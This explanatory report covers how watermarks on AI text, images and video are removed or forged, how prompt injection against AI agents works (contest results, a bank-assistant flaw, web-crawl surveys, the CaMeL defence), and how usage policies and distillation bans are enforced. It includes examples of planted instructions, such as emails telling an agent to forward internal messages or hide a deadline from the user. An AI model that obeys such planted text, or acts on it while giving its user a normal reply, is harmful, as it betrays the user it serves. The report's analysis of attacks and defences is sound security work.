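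People's indifference to watermarks is likely to weaken as more people use detectors. Gemini's watermark had little effect on the people whose text contained it, so they had little reason to remove it. The announcement of Claude's watermark alarmed people who, in Dellinger's account, did not want others to know they used AI for work, even though almost nobody could check. If a university began to punish students based on a detector's results, every student who secretly used Claude would have a reason to spend a few seconds getting the text paraphrased. More and more of the students it caught would be those who had not heard of the watermark or who thought they were allowed to use Claude.

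## Labels and watermarks on AI images and video

A text watermark like Claude's lies entirely in the choice of words, but companies have more ways to mark a picture or a video. A visible logo shows viewers that AI was involved, but anyone can crop it out or paint over it. Provenance metadata is a signed note attached to the file that says how it was made, usually in a format from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The note is hard to fake without the signing key but easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it, and platforms may strip it when they re-encode an upload. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthID-Image* that people often remove it by accident.

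An invisible watermark is a set of changes to the pixels that are too small to notice. It can survive a screenshot, so someone who wants to remove it has to alter the picture itself. The European rule that led Anthropic to watermark Claude's text also applies to pictures and video.

### Sora 2's logo

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Every video had a visible logo, a small cloud with cartoon eyes, as well as C2PA metadata. Within about a week, half a dozen websites offered to remove the logo. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* describes a test of three, all of which removed the logo cleanly within seconds. Hany Farid, an expert on manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable, because people had released similar tools within hours of the launch of earlier models with visible marks.

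Many people had a reason to use such a site. One AI-generated video of a woman on a train proposing to a stranger got almost five million likes on TikTok in a copy without a watermark. Rachel Tobac, who runs a security company, told 404 Media that accounts posting such videos want to earn as much as they can from TikTok's creator payments before platforms learn to limit them. She also showed the reporters more harmful examples, including a child begging for bail money and a woman falsely telling the news that her polling place had closed.

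OpenAI also had an internal search tool that could trace a video back to Sora from its pictures or sound. Removing the logo and the metadata doesn't defeat such a tool, but viewers can't use it.

In August 2026 Google began letting users switch off Gemini's visible watermark. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content* that the hidden SynthID watermark would remain. Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) reported that the change covers images, videos and music, and that the files also keep their C2PA data. Viewers lose a warning they could see without any tool, but people who only want a clean picture no longer need a removal program, which might also damage the hidden watermark.

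### How SynthID marks a picture

Unlike the text version, SynthID for images uses a neural network, called the encoder, to add a faint pattern after an AI model has finished a picture. Another network, the decoder, later calculates a score for whether the pattern is present and reads a hidden message that can identify the service or customer the picture came from. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, and that OpenAI had agreed to adopt the system.

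Google DeepMind tested a version of SynthID for outside partners on 30 kinds of alteration, such as compression, cropping, rotation and colour changes. With a threshold that wrongly flagged one unmarked picture in 1,000, the detector recognised 99.72 percent of marked pictures under the worst alterations, compared with 83.37 percent for the next best system. With several alterations combined at full strength, SynthID recognised 98.06 percent and the next best system 55.96 percent.

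These results are excellent, but they come from a static test. *Disentangle and Drop* (2026) describes a program trained to remove watermarks. The program worked on seven families of watermarks, and the paper concludes that a watermark must withstand more than compression, resizing and blur. Gowal and colleagues treat resistance to deliberate attacks as a separate problem. They call perfect security impossible and say they focused on making the most important attacks difficult and expensive.

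### Why an attacker knows where to look

Kassis and Hengartner, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, describe in *UnMarker* a tool they built that removes watermarks without information about how they work. They reasoned that a detector has to examine the same limited set of features in every picture, and they tried to work out which features could hold a mark both invisible and durable.

Individual pixel values are a poor place for a watermark because they differ so much from one picture to the next. Forcing them into a fixed pattern would leave visible flaws, unless the mark were in the background, where cropping could remove it. A picture can also be described as a sum of waves, some varying slowly across it, as in a clear sky, and others quickly, as at the edge of a face. The positions of the waves determine what the picture shows, so they also differ too much. Their strengths are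 much more alike from picture to picture, with slow waves strong and fast ones weak. A detector can find a small, consistent change in those strengths even when people can't see it, and the change largely survives cropping.

UnMarker therefore disturbs the strengths of the waves as much as it can without visibly changing the picture, as measured by a model of human vision. It also crops the edges slightly. Most watermarks are in the fast waves, where small changes are enough to destroy them. "Semantic" watermarks, which may alter a picture's texture or composition, are in the slow waves and are harder to destroy.

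The first version of the paper *UnMarker* (2024) reports results for seven watermarks, with 100 pictures each. Before the attack, the detectors recognised nearly all the marked pictures.

| Watermark | Type | Pictures still detected after UnMarker |
|---|---|---|
| Yu1 | Ordinary | 31% |
| Yu2 | Ordinary | 0% |
| HiDDeN | Ordinary | 0% |
| PTW | Ordinary | 11% |
| Stable Signature (Meta) | Ordinary | 4% |
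| StegaStamp | Semantic | 43% |
| Tree-Ring | Semantic | 40% |

A watermark can still be useful when its detection rate falls below 50 percent, although Kassis and Hengartner consider it useless at that point because a random guess would do better. A random guess would also flag half of all unmarked pictures, while these detectors were set to flag only 1 or 2 percent of them. A StegaStamp picture treated with UnMarker has a 57 percent chance of escaping detection. If each result were independent, a propagandist who posted ten such pictures would have about a 0.4 percent chance of getting them all past the detector. But a fraudster who needed only one convincing picture would have a 57 percent chance.

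The attack took up to five minutes per picture on an Nvidia A100, a powerful data-centre chip. At the paper's rental price of $32.77 an hour, each picture cost at most $2.73. That might deter someone making a joke, but it would be trivial for someone planning a large fraud.

The researchers asked AI companies for access to test their systems but never got a reply. They later tested SynthID anyway. According to United Nations University, Kassis told The Register that UnMarker had cut SynthID's detection rate from 100 percent to around 21 percent. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* reports that UnMarker succeeded more than 50 percent of the time across models including those with SynthID and Stable Signature.

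### Faster attacks, including on SynthID

Researchers at the University of Maryland broke the existing image watermarks in 2023, before UnMarker, by adding noise to a picture and having an AI model clean it up. Afifi-Sabet reported in *We broke them all* that the researchers still thought a robust watermark was "challenging, but not necessarily impossible".

In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a watermark-removal contest, "Erasing the Invisible". According to *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026), attacks were more effective when the attacker knew the watermarking method, even without its secret key. Keeping the method secret therefore gives some protection, but perhaps not much. The paper also shows that adding a second watermark can make the first undetectable.

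*MarkNull* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest test of SynthID. The researchers made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, applied nine removal methods to them, and asked Gemini whether each result still had the watermark. Eight methods, including UnMarker and two versions of the researchers' own attack, removed it every time, while a simple method that compresses and rebuilds the picture never removed it.

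Twenty pictures is a small sample, but 20 successes out of 20 would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 86 percent. A more serious concern is that Gemini's answers have sometimes been unreliable. However, it still detected the watermark after the one method that failed to remove it, so it was not missing the watermark in every altered picture.

One version of the new attack takes half a second per picture on an A100, which costs less than half a cent at the price Kassis and Hengartner quoted. Cao and colleagues measured more than 700 seconds for UnMarker, over twice the maximum its inventors gave. The new attack is hundreds of times faster by either figure. Cao and colleagues also published their code and trained model.

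Their results cast doubt on the claim that UnMarker works on every watermark. Across eight watermarks that hide a message, the decoder still read an average of 92 percent of the message correctly after UnMarker, where guessing would give 50 percent. On Stable Signature it read 93 percent, while UnMarker's inventors had reported 53 percent. Either team's settings could explain the difference, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's attack than their own. The slower version of the new attack lowered the average to 53 percent. It also lowered accuracy to about the level of guessing on two video watermarks, though the researchers tested only short, small clips.

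### Traces that removal leaves behind

Removing a watermark can leave evidence that someone removed it. *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026) describes tests of six removal methods, each with a detector trained to recognise its output. The detectors caught at least 99 percent of pictures treated with these methods when set to wrongly flag 1 percent of other pictures. In a separate check of 750 treated pictures, only one had lost its watermark, stayed close enough to the original and escaped detection.

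These detectors were tested on the same removal methods they were trained on, so the results are little evidence of how well they would detect a new one. *RemTraceNet* (2026) extends the approach to 23 removal methods but also needs examples of each. *Vanishing Watermarks* (2026), by contrast, reports no obvious consistent traces after removal with image-generating models, and treats detecting such removal as an open problem. Both findings can be true, because a trained detector can pick up traces that are not obvious. Cao and colleagues detected many images altered with their own attack by having a model reconstruct each image and measuring the difference between the two, but the fast version of the attack was harder to detect reliably.

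Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate is a problem if removal is rare. Suppose someone has removed the watermark from 100 of 100,000 pictures. The detector would catch 99 of them and wrongly flag 999 others, so only about one in eleven flagged pictures would have had a watermark removed. The detector is more useful to a fact-checker with a few suspicious pictures than to a social network checking every upload.

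### Forged watermarks

A forger can put an AI company's watermark on a genuine picture so that a detector will flag it as AI-generated. A politician photographed taking a bribe would have a reason to do this, to discredit the photo. *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models* (2025) shows that an attacker may need only one watermarked picture to copy its mark onto others. In *Reject and Report* (2026), researchers imprinted a watermark on a real photograph from a US military archive.

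*Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) points out that forgery can also make an AI company appear responsible for something its model never produced, or get an ordinary user blamed for it. Forgery is more damaging than removal in one respect, because if people can forge a mark, finding it no longer proves anything, even for pictures nobody has tampered with. *Reject and Report* proposes a watermark designed to make forgeries recognisable.

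A developer known as Aloshdenny claimed to have worked out the pattern of Google's SynthID watermark from 200 Gemini pictures and said others could use it to strip or insert the mark, according to TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered* (2026). Google denied the claim.

A real photograph can cause confusion without any forgery. SynthID marks pictures that Google's AI has edited or created, so even minor retouching with it may leave the mark on a real photograph. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the detector.

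Gemini has also given contradictory answers. In January, The Intercept (2026) asked it about a doctored photograph posted by the White House. At first it detected Google's watermark, but in a third test its answer was that Google's AI had not made the picture. In *Warning*, Schenk (2026) reported both false positives and false negatives when he checked several files in the same chat. These errors happen without any attack, but they give anyone caught by a correct result a reason to dispute it.

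### Who bothers to remove a watermark

Many people who spread fakes leave the watermark in. In July 2026 Snopes identified a widely shared picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed as fake because it still had Google's SynthID watermark, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). Full Fact examined four fake videos that showed Muslims praying in British streets and had drawn hundreds of hostile comments. It found the same watermark in all four.

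Some people who share a fake or give it a false caption may not know that AI made it, so they have no reason to think about watermarks. Full Fact's *Image of crowd doesn’t show last weekend’s Unite the Kingdom march* is about a picture with a SynthID watermark that had been online since at least February 2026. Some people later claimed it showed a march in May, and others said it showed a Shakira concert.

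These cases show that SynthID can expose propaganda, but not how often it does. Fact-checkers can count the fakes in which they find a watermark, but the detector can't distinguish a fake whose maker removed the watermark from any other unmarked picture. It also can't identify pictures from generators that don't use SynthID. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, notes that only Google and a few other companies use it.

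A fraudster who expects a victim or a bank to check a picture has good reason to spend half a cent removing the mark. A propagandist may not bother if the post will reach its audience before anyone checks it. Most people who make pictures for fun gain nothing by removing a mark they can't see. As with text, wider use of detectors could change that. People had used the check in Gemini 50 million times by May 2026, and Google was extending it to Search and Chrome, according to Rijo. If platforms began to pay less for marked videos, the accounts that removed Sora's logo would have a reason to remove SynthID too.

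A detector can have a high overall success rate and still miss most fakes from the people it most needs to catch. Suppose people make 1,000 fakes with tools that use SynthID, and 900 of them keep the mark intact. The other 100 come from fraudsters who use a removal program that leaves the mark detectable in 21 percent of cases, the rate Kassis gave for UnMarker. The detector would recognise about 92 percent of all the fakes, but only 21 of the fraudsters' 100.

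## Prompt injection against AI agents

An AI agent is a system that can act for its user as well as answer questions. To attack another person's agent, an attacker only has to put text where the agent will read it, whereas someone who wants to remove a watermark already has the file.

Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and edit the user's shopping list, and the user asks it to summarize the day's messages. One message is a newsletter containing white text on a white background that tells any AI assistant to add a pineapple to the list. The software around the model fetches the messages and puts their text after the user's request. The model reads all of it and writes what should come next, which may be a summary or a command to change the list. If it writes the command, the software adds the pineapple.

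The same steps are harmful when the hidden line asks for something worse, as in Anthropic's example of an email that tells the agent to forward the last month of internal messages to the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim, because they can send the same email to a thousand inboxes.

Prompt injection works because the user's request and outside material, such as a newsletter, reach the model as one sequence of tokens. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) points out that many applications have no reliable way to keep instructions separate from data. A developer can mark where the newsletter begins, but training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in marked text and doesn't prevent it from doing so. Developers can't train the model to ignore every instruction in outside material, because users often want an agent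 to follow a recipe or carry out a request in a colleague's email.

Injected instructions can reach an agent by unlikely routes. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a flaw in the assistant of a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. An attacker could send a customer €0.02 and write instructions in the payment's description. When the customer asked the assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme, whose company sells security for AI agents, found the flaw while testing the assistant for the bank.

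### What attackers achieve in contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that the security company Gray Swan AI ran in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among the sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules, competing for $171,800 in prizes. The agents ran on 22 leading models and had simulated tools. In one of the 44 scenarios, participants tried to get a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Participants succeeded more than 62,000 times across all scenarios, and every model failed repeatedly.

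About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded across two kinds of attack. Participants either played the user and tried to persuade the agent to break its rules, or planted text in material the agent would read. Planted text succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct conversation. For forbidden actions, such as unauthorised purchases, the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 percent.

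A year later, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported on a contest that used only planted text. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contained instructions for the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

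Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess or discover both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

### Current models

Developers report that prompt injection succeeds much less often than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time against major models released up to July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a success rate of 8.5 percent within 15 tries, down from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported 1 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, also within 15 tries. Both companies used about 1,800 attacks from Gray Swan's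 contests, but OpenAI tested its model with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested without its protections against prompt injection.

These tests are static. Anthropic, citing the adaptive retests by Nasr and colleagues, also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1. The browser test used attacks that testers had developed against an older Claude model. The added protections are detectors that look for planted instructions and, in the browser test, a classifier that also blocks dangerous actions.

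| Setting | Tries per scenario | Tries that succeed | Tries that succeed with added protections | Scenarios broken despite the protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, original Shade | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The first two rows show results for the same model. Gray Swan trained the second attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, and the attack success rate was six times as high.

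Another of Anthropic's safeguards contributed to the high rates in coding. When a filter against cybersecurity misuse stops a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. In the stronger test this happened with about 64 percent of requests. Without the added protections, every successful attack was on the older model, and none was among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those requests may have contained weaker attacks, since the filter had diverted the ones that looked most dangerous. But users get answers from both models, so the filter can still expose them to prompt injection.

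Anthropic calls its coding tests deliberately permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the tests. Real attackers don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts may expose them. However, anyone can subscribe to a popular assistant, test attacks on their own account, and send a victim only the text that worked.

### What turns up on the web

Attacks on the open web have been much cruder. In April 2026, Google's security team published the results of a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The team searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place, and checked the results by hand. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and attempts to keep AI systems away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading.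 A few site owners planted instructions to steal data or delete files, but most seemed to be experimenting or joking. The team did not find significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the archive's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, and found such instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight in every million. With two other sources, they collected 15,387 instructions in total and sorted them by purpose, though some had more than one.

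| Purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Fifty-four templates accounted for 95 percent of the instructions, so most people were copying instructions rather than writing their own. The researchers also tested the instructions on 13 models that were summarising web pages. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8 percent of the time when they received plain text. When the page's structure was preserved, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

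Both searches relied on known phrases, so they would miss subtler attacks. Successful attackers in the 2025 contest often imitated system messages or the model's own reasoning. The archive also leaves out email, private documents and most social media, where an attacker could target a particular person. Counting planted instructions doesn't measure how many agents followed them or how much that harmed their users.

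By the summer of 2026, some attackers seemed to be after money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

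Agents have also been involved in real security incidents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviews evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and lists incidents including destructive instructions, worms that spread through software packages, and "confused deputies", programs that outsiders trick into misusing their authority. Not all of these were prompt injections. Matsuoka found no public case of the scenario that most concerned him, in which someone plants dormant instructions in many agents and later triggers them all to destroy data.

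### Why attackers have held back

Better defenses can't be the main reason for the lack of serious attacks. The web pages in Khodayari and colleagues' study date from October 2025, only months after the release of models that failed about half the time within ten tries. Defenses partly explain why crude instructions seldom work now, but criminals could have copied much better instructions from published research.

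Some attacks have probably gone unnoticed and unreported, because an agent can do something harmful and then give its user a normal reply, as Dziemian and colleagues' contest showed. But the searches of the web didn't depend on victims noticing the attacks. If skilled attackers had been planting text widely on public pages, the searches should have found some of it. Unnoticed attacks are more likely in email and private documents.

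The low value of the targets fits the evidence better. Most of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were aimed at programs that collect web pages, which usually have no access to anyone's email or money. A thief who plants text on a public page can't tell whether the next agent to read it can make a payment. According to Google, even a compromised AI system often could not carry out malicious actions reliably. A low chance of success and a small reward also protect ignored targets in ordinary cybercrime.

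Criminals also have easier ways to steal. Google notes that criminals weigh costs against benefits and used to regard prompt injection as exotic and difficult. The flaw at the bank let an attacker deliver a phishing message, which criminals can already do by email without studying anyone's AI assistant. A message inside the bank's own app would be more convincing, but the thief would still have to persuade the customer to act on it. Nobody has measured how the profits compare, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that valuable targets are lacking.

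The gap between contests and ordinary use is narrowing because real attacks are increasing and the best models have become much harder to hijack. Google's count of malicious instructions rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though it did not publish the count itself. The company expects more attacks and more sophisticated ones, because agents can now do more for whoever controls them and attackers can use agents to automate their own work. Attackers will probably take an interest first in agents that can spend money or read confidential files, and many of those will run on models less resistant than Fable 5.1. In Anthropic's comparison, attackers with 15 tries succeeded between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most other developers' leading models.

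### Detecting attacks and limiting what an agent can do

A detector classifies text as hostile or harmless, and it can be wrong. The software developer Simon Willison argues that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is effectively worthless as security, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1 percent and needs to succeed only once. That is a fair description of a filter that has to stop a persistent attacker, but it is too strong when the attacks are mostly copied from templates.

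The alternative is to limit what the agent can do. An assistant that can't send email can't forward anyone's messages, however persuasive the planted text is. Matsuoka observes that an agent without permission to change protected data can't delete it on its own. Anthropic considers any agent exposed if it can both read private data and act for its user, so removing either ability gives real protection, but it also makes the agent much less useful.

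*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system meant to let an agent both read outside material and use tools. It divides the work between two models. The privileged model sees the user's request but none of the outside material, and writes a short program to carry out the request. The quarantined model reads the outside material but can't use any tools.

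Suppose the user asks the assistant to put the restaurant from Anna's email in the calendar. The privileged model writes a program that fetches Anna's latest email, has the quarantined model extract the restaurant's name, and creates a calendar entry with that name. If the email also contains the line about the pineapple, it may well fool the quarantined model. But the program has no step that changes the shopping list, and the quarantined model can't add one.

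Fixing the steps in advance doesn't protect the data those steps use. If the user asks the assistant to send a report to the address in Anna's email, planted text could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the program would send the report there. CaMeL therefore runs the program in an interpreter that tracks where each piece of data came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a security policy, which might forbid sending a private file to an address taken from an untrusted message. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives a changed recipient address as an example of what these checks can stop.

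Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on the 97 user tasks of the *AgentDojo* (2024) benchmark. CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with its guarantee in force, while a system with no defense completed 84 percent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the loss comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing programs. CaMeL's result is good compared with those of the filters that Nasr and colleagues tested, some of which reduced task completion far more and still let most adaptive attacks through.

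The guarantee covers actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of what the assistant tells its user. Planted text can still make the quarantined model give a false summary or the wrong restaurant. It could also produce a phishing message like the one at the bank, because the assistant would only be describing transactions, as the customer asked. The guarantee also depends on policies that somebody has to write. A policy that allows too much will let data out, and an overly strict one will keep interrupting users for approval, who may then tire of the requests and approve a harmful action without reading it.

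CaMeL is least suitable when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. If a user says "do whatever Anna's email asks", the steps are in the email, which is untrusted, and the privileged model can't plan them without seeing it. An agent that follows such requests has to let outside text direct it to some extent, so its safety depends on limiting its permissions.

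## Usage policies, access limits and the monitoring behind them

AI companies' usage policies forbid everything from fraud to training a rival model. Unlike permissions, which limit what an agent can do, a policy on its own doesn't stop anyone. It influences people who want to comply and people who fear detection.

Breaking a rule that has no technical barrier behind it costs almost nothing and is certain to succeed. In the attacker's sum, p is then 1 and C is 0, so p × V > C + L becomes

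V > L

Anyone willing to break rules will break a usage rule if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. The company that sets the rule can raise that penalty only by detecting breaches and punishing them. It can hardly do this for a request to web crawlers or a licence on a downloaded model, but it has a better chance with a service that runs on its own computers.

### Requests to web crawlers

A crawler is a program that collects web pages automatically. Since 1994, website owners have used a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may visit which pages. Each group of rules names a crawler, or uses an asterisk to address all of them, and lists the parts of the site to avoid. Some files also request a delay between visits. A cooperative crawler downloads the file first and follows it, but the file doesn't block a crawler that ignores it. Crawlers also supply their own names, which can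 be false.

For years the biggest crawlers had little reason to ignore a website's robots.txt file. Websites wanted to appear in search results, and a study of more than 7,500 sites, cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), found that they allowed popular search crawlers such as Google's and Yahoo's more often than others. AI companies, however, wanted text for training, which doesn't necessarily bring a website any visitors. An audit of the websites behind widely used training datasets, summarised in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), found that restrictions on crawlers rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024, and that site owners restricted OpenAI's crawlers more often than those of other developers.

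*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) measured how bots responded to robots.txt rules of different strictness. When the file banned all visits, the researchers measured compliance as the share of a bot's requests that were for robots.txt itself, so a bot that read the file and then left scored 1. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, from a request to slow down to a complete ban. This pattern would be expected if bots follow rules only when they have little reason to break them, because slowing down only delays a crawler, while obeying a ban stops it from collecting any pages.

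The score is a rough measure because it depends on how often a bot rereads robots.txt. A bot that downloads ten forbidden pages scores 0.5 if it checks the file ten times and 0.9 if it checks 90 times.

AI companies' crawlers complied more often in this study than press reports had suggested. Crawlers for AI assistants and AI search complied almost as often as those of search-optimisation companies, which had the highest rate. Compliance varied widely between individual bots. Earlier studies cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* also had mixed results. One found moderate compliance by AI bots, and another found that the major AI crawlers generally complied.

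Large companies have some reason to obey robots.txt even when nothing blocks their crawlers. Websites record the crawlers' names, and according to one legal analysis, ignoring robots.txt may have legal consequences. But studies of named crawlers miss any that pretend to be ordinary visitors. An honest company can also look bad if someone else's bot uses its crawler's name.

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, has introduced an extra line for robots.txt that states separate preferences for search, AI training and the use of pages as input to AI. This helps companies that want to respect a site's wishes but couldn't tell what they were, though it doesn't stop other companies from ignoring them.

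### Licences on downloadable models

Meta lets people download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. In 2024 its licence prohibited military use, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024). That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama to develop a tool with potential military applications, in a story Dawn carried as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The story drew on a June paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which belonged to the People's Liberation Army.

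A downloaded model runs entirely on the user's computer, so the developer receives no record of the questions or answers and has no account to close. The developer can remove the model from its own website, but that doesn't affect copies elsewhere. It can also declare that someone has lost the right to use the model, but to enforce this it must find out who is using it and persuade a court with authority over them. In this case the evidence came from the researchers' own paper, and a military laboratory that published nothing could have used Llama without Meta knowing.

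William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, doubted that anyone could keep such technology from China. "No, I don't see how you can," he told Reuters, in a story Pakistan Today carried as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. He thought Chinese and American scientists worked together too closely for China to miss out on new developments.

In the same month, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies use Llama, as RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted in a commentary on military AI. American agencies had reason to wait for permission because they could expect lawyers and auditors to read the licence, but the Chinese researchers had gone ahead without permission. The ban therefore constrained the US government more than the foreign military it might have been expected to deter.

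Llama's licence also matters less to China than it did. Chinese companies now publish capable models of their own, and Chinese military researchers have used American models that can't be downloaded. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents. In one paper, members of a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit described using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise sensitive source code, then training a Chinese model on the summaries and running it inside military networks. OpenAI could in principle have noticed the requests to GPT-3.5, but it has no more control over the Chinese model than Meta has over a copy of Llama.

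### Terms against training a rival

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. The stronger model, or teacher, answers many questions, and developers use the answers to train a student model, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Distillation doesn't require an enormous number of answers. According to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and made 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

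AI companies routinely distil their own models, and the practice is not illegal. But OpenAI's terms, with some exceptions, restrict developing competitors from its models' output, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of breaking both rules. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

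| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

The laboratories got access through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

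Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence from network addresses, technical details attached to requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in restricting competitors, and it used the findings to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

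Other American companies made similar complaints that month. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and Lawfare described a campaign of 100,000 queries to Google's Gemini. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's claim to US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. If Anthropic is right about who was responsible, its public accusations against three other laboratories in February evidently did not deter Alibaba.

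The rule's weakness is that the usual penalty, losing an account, hardly affects these companies. An ordinary business that has built a product on Claude would suffer badly from that loss, but a laboratory in China can't legitimately have an account, so it loses only a fake one.

Suppose each fake account costs $20 to replace and Anthropic closes it after 700 exchanges, roughly the average in the February figures. Replacing accounts then adds less than three cents per exchange, or about $460,000 for 16 million exchanges. If Anthropic closed each account after ten exchanges, the same campaign would cost $32 million in accounts. Closing accounts can slow a campaign, but how much depends mostly on how quickly Anthropic detects them.

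### The American accusation and the Chinese reply

In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

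China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. Moonshot had already denied a US government claim that it built its Kimi K3 model by distillation.

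The ministry is right that distillation is a standard technique, and the American agencies and Anthropic accept this. They object to access without permission, and the ministry didn't mention fake accounts in its statement. Its comparison with American companies is also weaker than it sounds because, as the ministry itself pointed out, China's open models are available to companies everywhere. An American company can therefore distil one without a fake account, though it may still have to respect a licence.

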